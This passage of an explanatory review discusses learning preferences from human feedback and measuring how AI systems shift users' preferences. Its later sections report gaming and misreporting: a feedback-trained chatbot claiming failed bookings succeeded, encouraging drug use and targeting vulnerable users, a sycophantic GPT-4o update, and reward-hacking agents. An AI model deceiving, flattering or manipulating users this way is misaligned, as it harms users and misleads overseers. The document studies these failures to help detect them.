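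The alignment theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. Some reward function must represent what the person wants over an unlimited future. She must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it, and she must imagine these futures using a fixed policy and a fixed rule for how the world changes. Her imagined world need not resemble the real one, but its starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

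Under these conditions, some pair $(r,V)$ reproduces all her choices between clips, and in *every* pair that does so, $r$ represents what she really wants. An AI with enough comparisons can therefore learn her goals without knowing whether her beliefs are right. This is easiest to see with clips that end in the same state. Their $V$ is the same and cancels, so any preference between them comes from the rewards.

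In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward function from two simulated people who disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. They needed about 15,000 comparisons between clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more influence, and faster when all clips ended in the same state. No person would answer that many questions about one grid, so a real system would have to generalise from fewer answers or pool answers from many people.

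The method also works for people who judge by partial return, because the AI can learn a $V$ of zero. If people judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs about the world, none of the three methods recovers the right goals in general.

The separation of $r$ from $V$ suggests a way to test what has changed in a user, though Marklund and Van Roy don't discuss it. An assistant could fit a separate $V$ to each week of Ana's answers while keeping one $r$ for all of them. If this fits as well as letting $r$ vary, her expectations may have changed while her goals stayed the same. Present bias would undermine this test. The theorem concerns preferences that give distant rewards full weight in the limit, and a hyperbolic discounter who rates a clip at different distances in time doesn't have a single ranking of this kind.

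### When a means becomes an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slightly mistaking an expectation for a reward can lead to the worst possible outcome. The mistake can look harmless because the AI might still do what the person wants. If Ana approves of enrolling in a course because she expects to learn Italian, an AI that treats enrolment as slightly rewarding might simply help her learn the language.

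Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward $M$, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, the best policy is to repeat the full cycle, which takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the AI's learned reward is correct except that it assigns the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people approve of reaching it. Under this learned reward, staying in that state earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns only 105/102, or about 1.03. The AI therefore stays there forever, and the person gets −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

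Much less confusion would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues describe the learned reward, after allowing for changes of scale, as a mixture of the true reward and the value function. In this case, the AI stops at the intermediate state once the value function makes up just over 2 per cent of the mixture. The proportion needed gets smaller as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to revisit.

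A common training method, in which people compare two single moves from the same state, can produce far more confusion than this. The moves differ largely in where they lead. If people choose by bootstrapped return but the AI assumes partial return, the AI has no $V$ to account for their expectations, so it treats those expectations as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind covering all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

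They point to an earlier experiment in which an AI learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder and fetch a key. People evidently liked to see it climb, and the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder, where its learned reward was high. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until she no longer needs therapy. An AI that learned to value the short exercises for their own sake could repeat them indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop supplying reward.

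The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and the game is one observed case. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when a valuable goal is hard to revisit and a merely promising state is easy to stay in. Many services that people hope to stop needing, such as debt advice or language lessons, seem to fit that description.

### What people believe about the AI

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that a person who judges a clip of an AI draws on her beliefs about how well that AI will cope after the clip ends. A fast road along a cliff is the better choice for an expert driver but not for a clumsy one. If she overestimates the AI's driving, she will prefer the clip in which it takes the cliff road, and the AI may learn to take a road it can't drive safely.

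Dandekar and colleagues tested this on 259 people who compared pairs of videos of a self-driving car. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw neither. After the researchers removed inattentive participants and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people.

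Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The result is moderate evidence that beliefs about an AI affect feedback, so a user's ratings could change after one bad experience with her assistant while her values stay the same.

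Simulations gave only partial support to the remedy of telling people the truth about the AI's abilities. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents that made random moves at a fixed rate on a grid with cliffs. When the rate was 30 or 50 per cent, feedback based on the correct rate gave the best results. At 10 per cent, feedback based on the false assumption that the agent was flawless did better, with an average return of 3.1 against 1.5 for feedback based on the correct rate.

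People can also be wrong about what the AI has already done. In a well-known early case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball rewarded it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the AI should credit the feedback to what the evaluator *believed* had happened. In their model she values a few features, and her rating of an observation $o$ is

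$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

where $R_\omega$ is how much she likes feature $\omega$ and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly she believes it is present. The true value of the behaviour is the same sum with the real strengths in place of the believed ones.

One of their examples concerns a person who rates computer code. She cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code works. If she never notices a flaw in the code she sees, the AI can't infer $R$ for flaws from her ratings, and a reward function that favours flaws fits her feedback perfectly. One program in which she notices a flaw is enough to solve this problem. If she rates that program at −8 and an otherwise identical one, in which she missed the flaw, at 2, the AI can infer that a flaw is worth −10 to her and correct her rating of the second program from 2 to −8.

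Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the observations span all the combinations of features that can occur. They assume that the AI knows her features and what she believed about each observation. They suggest extracting approximate versions of these from large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it. For a changing user, the AI would also need to know when she held each belief, because Ana may learn to recognise security flaws halfway through.

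### Asking the user

Asking a person questions can reveal preferences and beliefs that their actions and ratings leave unclear. The two Anas at the gym behave identically but would answer differently if asked about a free pass. In Kosoy's Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, the AI learns about the user mainly by asking questions.

The AI writes each question in a formal language that can describe its whole model of the situation, including its own observations and actions, the user's rewards, which may be dynamically inconsistent, and anything that might manipulate her. It might ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of some quantity. Since hardly anyone could read such a question, the AI adds a plain-language annotation, which it must also use to convince the user that the translation is faithful. She first accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and answers the question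 only if she finds the annotation correct.

The AI and the user build a shared vocabulary gradually. The AI can define a new concept in terms the user has already accepted, or give examples of it if the range of possible meanings is narrow enough. With Ana, it might first settle what counts as "a restful evening" and then use that phrase to ask about holidays. Ana can also ask the AI questions in plain language. The AI translates each question into the formal language, presents arguments for and against the translation, and answers once she has accepted it. Kosoy would let the AI withhold parts of an answer that could corrupt the user, such as a detailed description of a possible future.

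Kosoy expects the answers to be imperfect in several ways, and treats each differently:

| The user | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Can't or won't answer | Assumes that the other answers are enough, or aims only to match a reference policy that knows what she is able to answer |
| Contradicts herself | Explains the contradiction and asks her to resolve it |
| Changes her answer | Trusts the later answer over the earlier one |
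| Must decide something irreversible | Asks for a committed answer at the point when it has to act, and not much earlier |

If Ana gives sun a probability of 0.5 and rain 0.7 for the same hour, the assistant points out that the two can't both be right. If she gives sun 0.5 on Wednesday and 0.1 on Thursday, it uses 0.1. Many cases are harder to classify. Someone who prefers the coast to the museum on Monday, the museum to the cinema on Tuesday and the cinema to the coast on Wednesday may be contradicting herself or changing her mind. The assistant has to decide whether the three answers express a single set of preferences before it knows whether to point out the conflict or use the latest answer.

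The commitment mechanism is meant to give her as much time to think as the situation allows. If the assistant can buy the museum ticket until Thursday night, it doesn't need a final decision on Monday. On Thursday it describes the best available trade-offs, here a guaranteed 5 against an even chance of 10 or 4, and asks for an answer it can act on. She may still change her mind afterwards, but then the assistant can no longer promise the best overall result, only the best one still achievable.

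Asking for a person's preferences late helps when time brings information or reflection, but it leaves the decision to the self who exists at the deadline. If the person has present bias, that may be the self most open to temptation. Trusting later answers over earlier ones has a similar weakness, since a later answer may have been shaped by weeks of flattery. Kosoy's game among selves replaces both rules with the user's own opinion of her future judgement, but an AI would still have to learn that opinion by asking her.

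Single answers are also noisy, as the repeated questions about kidney patients showed. If someone randomly gives her less usual answer a fifth of the time, asking three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about 10 per cent. Asking repeatedly is practical for a few important decisions but not for thousands of questions, so Kosoy allows the AI to predict most answers.

She describes the scheme as preliminary and does not prove that it achieves the subjective regret bound she designed it to achieve. Such a proof would have to show that useful questions are much easier to find than manipulative ones, that users can recognise a bad translation, and that the answers they can give contain enough information about their values. A commenter suggested that a design with so many parts needed a proof that it solves some simple formal problem. She doubted that alignment could be reduced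 to simple assumptions, and traced most of the parts to assumptions about people, such as that they can be manipulated or have limited access to their own values.

### Users who try to teach the system

People who know that a system is learning from them may change their behaviour to influence it. For example, they may skip a video they would like to watch because they don't want to be shown more like it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), Ali Shirali models such users as having a deliberate part of the mind that decides whether to engage with what an algorithm offers, and an impulsive part that decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement, so it can treat a long session as valuable when it isn't.

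The deliberate part first commits to a strategy, and the algorithm then responds with whatever maximises engagement given what it observes. Shirali finds that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can align the algorithm with their real interests, while other users end up serving the algorithm's objective.

A simplified example leaves out most of his model but shows the idea. Each evening an app offers Ana either gossip clips or an Italian lesson. Once she starts watching clips, she continues for an hour, but they are worth only 1 to her. A lesson keeps her attention for twenty minutes and is worth 3. As long as she opens the clips, the app will keep offering them. If she keeps skipping them, she gets nothing on those evenings, but the app tries lessons after, say, ten evenings. The change takes that long because many people who enjoy clips also skip them when they are busy.

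Over $H$ evenings, opening the clips is worth $H$ to her and holding out is worth $3(H-10)$, so holding out is better only if $H$ is above 15. If she plans 14 evenings ahead, she will open the clips every evening, and the app will treat this as confirming its estimate of her preferences.

Shirali's remedy is a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click. If the app adds a "show me less of this" button that takes effort worth 0.5, people who are merely busy won't bother with it, so pressing it is stronger evidence of Ana's preferences than closing the app. If two presses are enough for the app to infer what she prefers, holding out is worth $3(H-2) - 1$, which exceeds $H$ once $H$ is above 3.5, so she needs to plan four evenings ahead instead of sixteen. A button that took no effort would be less informative, because people would also press it on a whim.

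The model assumes the deliberate part can commit. A naive planner with present bias would keep putting off the first evening without clips. The signal helps her too, since it reduces the number of evenings on which she has to resist, but she still has to resist on the first.

Strategic behaviour also complicates every method that learns from choices. On evenings when Ana holds out, she turns down clips she would mildly enjoy, and an AI that takes each refusal at face value will conclude that she dislikes them.

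## Checking whether a deployed system shifts its users' preferences

An assistant may correctly infer what Ana wants today, but that doesn't show whether it made her want it. People's preferences change even without an assistant, so a record of Ana's preferences isn't enough to show that the assistant influenced them.

Suppose a video app asks its users how much they want to see celebrity gossip, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 40 in January and 55 in March, but a scandal in February might explain the rise. If the developer had withheld the app from a random group of people, and their average had risen from 40 to 50, the app would account for only 5 of the 15 points. To find out whether the change was good for the users, the developer could ask them in June whether they are glad they watched so much gossip.

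| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The same users before and after use | That they changed, and by how much | Whether the system caused the change |
| Random groups with and without the system | The system's average effect | Which individuals it changed, or whether the change was good for them |
| Approval in the moment and approval later | Whether users still approve once they have seen the results | Whether they now judge better or have only come to judge differently |

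The comparison between random groups also assumes that the system doesn't affect people who aren't using it. If the app's popularity leads newspapers to print more gossip, the group without the app will change too, and the comparison will understate the app's effect.

### What engagement leaves out

Most platforms rely on engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, because they rarely ask users what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when a platform treats engagement as a sign of satisfaction, assuming that the platform wants to help its users.

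As in Shirali's model, the user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side takes another with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave. It gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected value of a session and its expected length are

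$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, she stays away and both are zero. With $\bar v$ at 2 and $W$ at 1, the formulas give these results for Ana:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items watched | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
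| More tempting | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that sees Ana's sessions grow from five items to ten can't tell whether it has doubled their value to her or reduced it to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero value. Above that level the user quits, so a platform that kept raising moreishness would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly disappear.

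Ana's preferences stay fixed throughout this example, so we can't conclude from longer sessions that a platform has changed its users' preferences. Sessions might, however, lengthen by the same amount if it had.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what users say they want in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

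The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). People felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets (0.17). Overall, they wanted to see them very slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), but they wanted to see the algorithm's political tweets less (0.18). Yet earlier tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

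Ranking by stated preference had drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each reader most wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell. But partisanship fell mainly because tweets from the reader's political opponents disappeared, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

The study compares two selections of tweets at one moment, so it doesn't show a lasting change in anyone's views. Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Twitter's algorithm also influenced the study's baseline, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

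A platform can make better use of the few explicit answers it gets. Milli's (2022) thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, used one strong signal, such as a click on "don't show me this", to learn how well likes, replies and other behaviour indicate that a user values something. She applied the method to millions of Twitter users. It gives a better estimate of what they value now, but years of using the platform may already have changed those values.

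### Predicting a shift before release

Ideally, a platform would find out how a new recommender changes people before exposing them to it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using records of what users saw and chose.

Carroll and colleagues first train a neural network to predict each user's next choice. The network estimates the user's current preferences and then applies an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The platform can then simulate a recommender it hasn't released. The recommender offers a list, the network predicts what the user will pick, and the simulation adds that choice to her history before the next round. Running the same simulation with randomly chosen items estimates how her preferences would develop without a recommender, which they call natural preference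 shifts.

They measure the difference by judging what the user consumes in two ways:

$$D = \sum_t E\big[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{natural}}\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she chooses, $u_t$ her preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{natural}}$ the preferences she would have had if she had been shown random items. Each product measures how much a person with those preferences would value the item. A large $D$ means she enjoys things she wouldn't have enjoyed if the recommender hadn't changed her.

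The table shows their results for simulated users, with the gap worked out from the two values they report:

| Recommender | Value by the preferences it produces | Value by natural preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

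The long-term recommender scores best when judged by its users' new preferences and worst when judged by the preferences they would otherwise have had. The penalty removes most of the gap and reduces engagement by about 30 per cent.

These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real platform can observe. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's estimates instead, the gap for the long-term recommender was 3.53, less than half its true size. The network still correctly ranked the recommenders with and without the penalty, so it could help a platform choose between them. It would be much less reliable for deciding whether a shift was small enough to accept.

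The researchers also made simulated users with certain tastes easier to predict, so that a recommender could do better by shifting users towards those tastes. The results therefore show that the method can detect and reduce a shift in favourable conditions, but not that real recommenders cause one.

### Chatbots that users rate too highly

Chatbot developers can get direct feedback by letting users click thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users and then trained on their ratings.

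Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some simulated users wanted to return to drugs or violence and rated the chatbot well when it supported this, so it learned to encourage them. Others asked it to book a ticket with a tool that failed. They couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In another version, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Anyone who checks only a system's average effect could miss this kind of harm. If a chatbot raised the appeal of a harmful habit by 20 points for 2 per cent of users and left the rest unaffected, the average would rise by only 0.4 points.

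Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to target users who reward such behaviour, but not how many real people would reward it, because the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation.

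OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

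Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI initially explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by Simon Willison, 2025).

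OpenAI's trial compared users with and without the update, which is the right way to find out what an update causes. But it measured users' approval, which is the wrong outcome because people can like a flattering answer and be worse off for it. The company's account also includes no measurements of whether users' beliefs or preferences changed, so the episode isn't evidence about lasting influence.

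There is some evidence of later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could give a user false beliefs, or in which the user left a moral judgement or personal decision to the AI. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

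In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than average. The researchers also found that some users sent personal messages written by Claude and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues don't establish that the people who liked these exchanges were the ones who later regretted them. For privacy reasons, they could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't follow users from one to the next. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. A better study would ask the same users to rate an exchange immediately and again a few weeks later, after they had acted on it.

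### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

A user can also keep returning to something she enjoys less and less. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. People usually like what they want, but they can want something without much liking it, as happens in some addictions.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI companionship separates them. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to befriend its user, at five levels from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these levels and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions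 a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the colder models. A developer who tested the models for one day would have greatly overestimated the long-term appeal of warmth.

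Attachment, by contrast, grew. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warmer models and increased faster over the month. People also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But they came to feel less understood by the AI, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

This is the best evidence here that an AI system can change what its users want, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. The size of the change is less certain. The increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access and some sadness was natural. The researchers also tested only modified versions of one system. However, Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat on the warm side of their scale.

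### How long changes of opinion last

The largest of these experiments concerns political opinions, which combine beliefs about the facts with preferences about what should happen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how much they agreed with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation. They randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral. The figures show how far agreement moved compared with the neutral chat:

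| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a human's length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

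False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. Misled participants would probably say they had learned something. Their reports would sound like legitimate change in Kosoy's sense, since better facts help people see what they already value.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main results.

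Behaviour followed a similar pattern in another experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

A single conversation therefore has a large immediate effect on opinion and a small lasting one. These models were instructed to persuade, so the results show how much AI can shift opinions, not how much an ordinary assistant does. But someone who uses an assistant every day may hear the same argument many times, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up.

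The follow-up also shows how hard it is to detect small lasting effects. Even with nearly 2,800 people, the estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A chatbot that moved 2 per cent of its users by 20 points would easily go unnoticed in a study of this size, unless the researchers knew which users to examine.

### Telling influence from help

None of these comparisons can separate harmful influence from good teaching. Suppose Ana takes up Italian so that she can order food on holiday, and after a year with an AI tutor she wants to read Italian novels. Her preferences have changed, a randomised trial would show that the tutor changed them, and she spends more time with it than she planned. An AI companion that made her dependent on it could produce the same results. Researchers have proposed several standards for telling such cases apart.

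**Earlier consent.** Suppose Ana feels lonely and signs up for a companion app, agreeing to a notice that she may become attached to it. A month later, she looks forward to the conversations more but enjoys them less. She consented to attachment, but presumably expected some benefit with it. If the notice had described the results of Kirk's trial in full and she had still agreed, the earlier-consent standard would approve an app that did nothing for her.

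Consent is only as good as the person's understanding of what will happen to her. It works better when it covers a limited period, followed by a break before she decides whether to continue. The break would have to be long enough for the first sadness to pass, because otherwise she might continue out of attachment. The tutor meets this standard fairly easily if Ana asked it to help her enjoy the language, but less clearly if she only wanted to learn enough to order food.

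Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write messages to his partner. He likes them, gives them a thumbs up and sends them. A week later he rereads them and feels that they weren't his own words. The thumbs up was misleading, and later endorsement is the right measure here because he can look at the messages again and the chatbot hasn't changed how he wants to speak to his partner.

The standard fails if the system has changed how the person judges, as it did with conspiracist Bob. Sharma and colleagues found real users who had acted on conspiracy theories they had adopted and the AI had confirmed. To get more informative answers from such users, a researcher could wait until they had spent some time away from the system, and tell them which of its claims were false before asking. An opinion that a user still holds after both steps is more likely to be something she learned. But she may also lose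 a sound opinion, since people forget true facts too.

**Change that would have happened anyway.** Carroll's natural preference shifts rest on this standard, and Ana's tutor fails it. Without the tutor, she would never have wanted to read Italian novels, so the method would flag her new interest just as it would flag a dependence on gossip. Carroll and his colleagues expect such false alarms and treat a departure from natural shifts as a reason to investigate, which is a sensible use of the measure. A recommender trained to avoid every departure would rule out helpful changes, as constrained real-time reward does.

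Comparing the AI tutor with a human tutor would solve this problem, because a good human teacher might also have given Ana a love of novels. The designer would then have to judge that a human teacher's influence is acceptable, which is reasonable for language lessons because people have long experience of what good teaching does. AI companions have no equally obvious human equivalent, since a friend has needs of her own and isn't available at every hour.

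An outcome that doesn't depend on the user's approval can help where these standards fall short. Ana can take a reading test, and if her Italian has improved, her growing interest looks like the result of successful teaching. In Kirk's trial, the measures of psychological and social health gave a reason to worry about the growing demand for companionship, which might otherwise have been mistaken for satisfaction. A developer should choose such outcomes before the trial, because afterwards it will be easy to find one that improved.

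If an assistant changes Ana's mind about immigration, a researcher can check whether its claims were true and whether it left out important ones. But no test measures whether her new opinion is better than her old one, the way a reading test measures whether her reading has improved.
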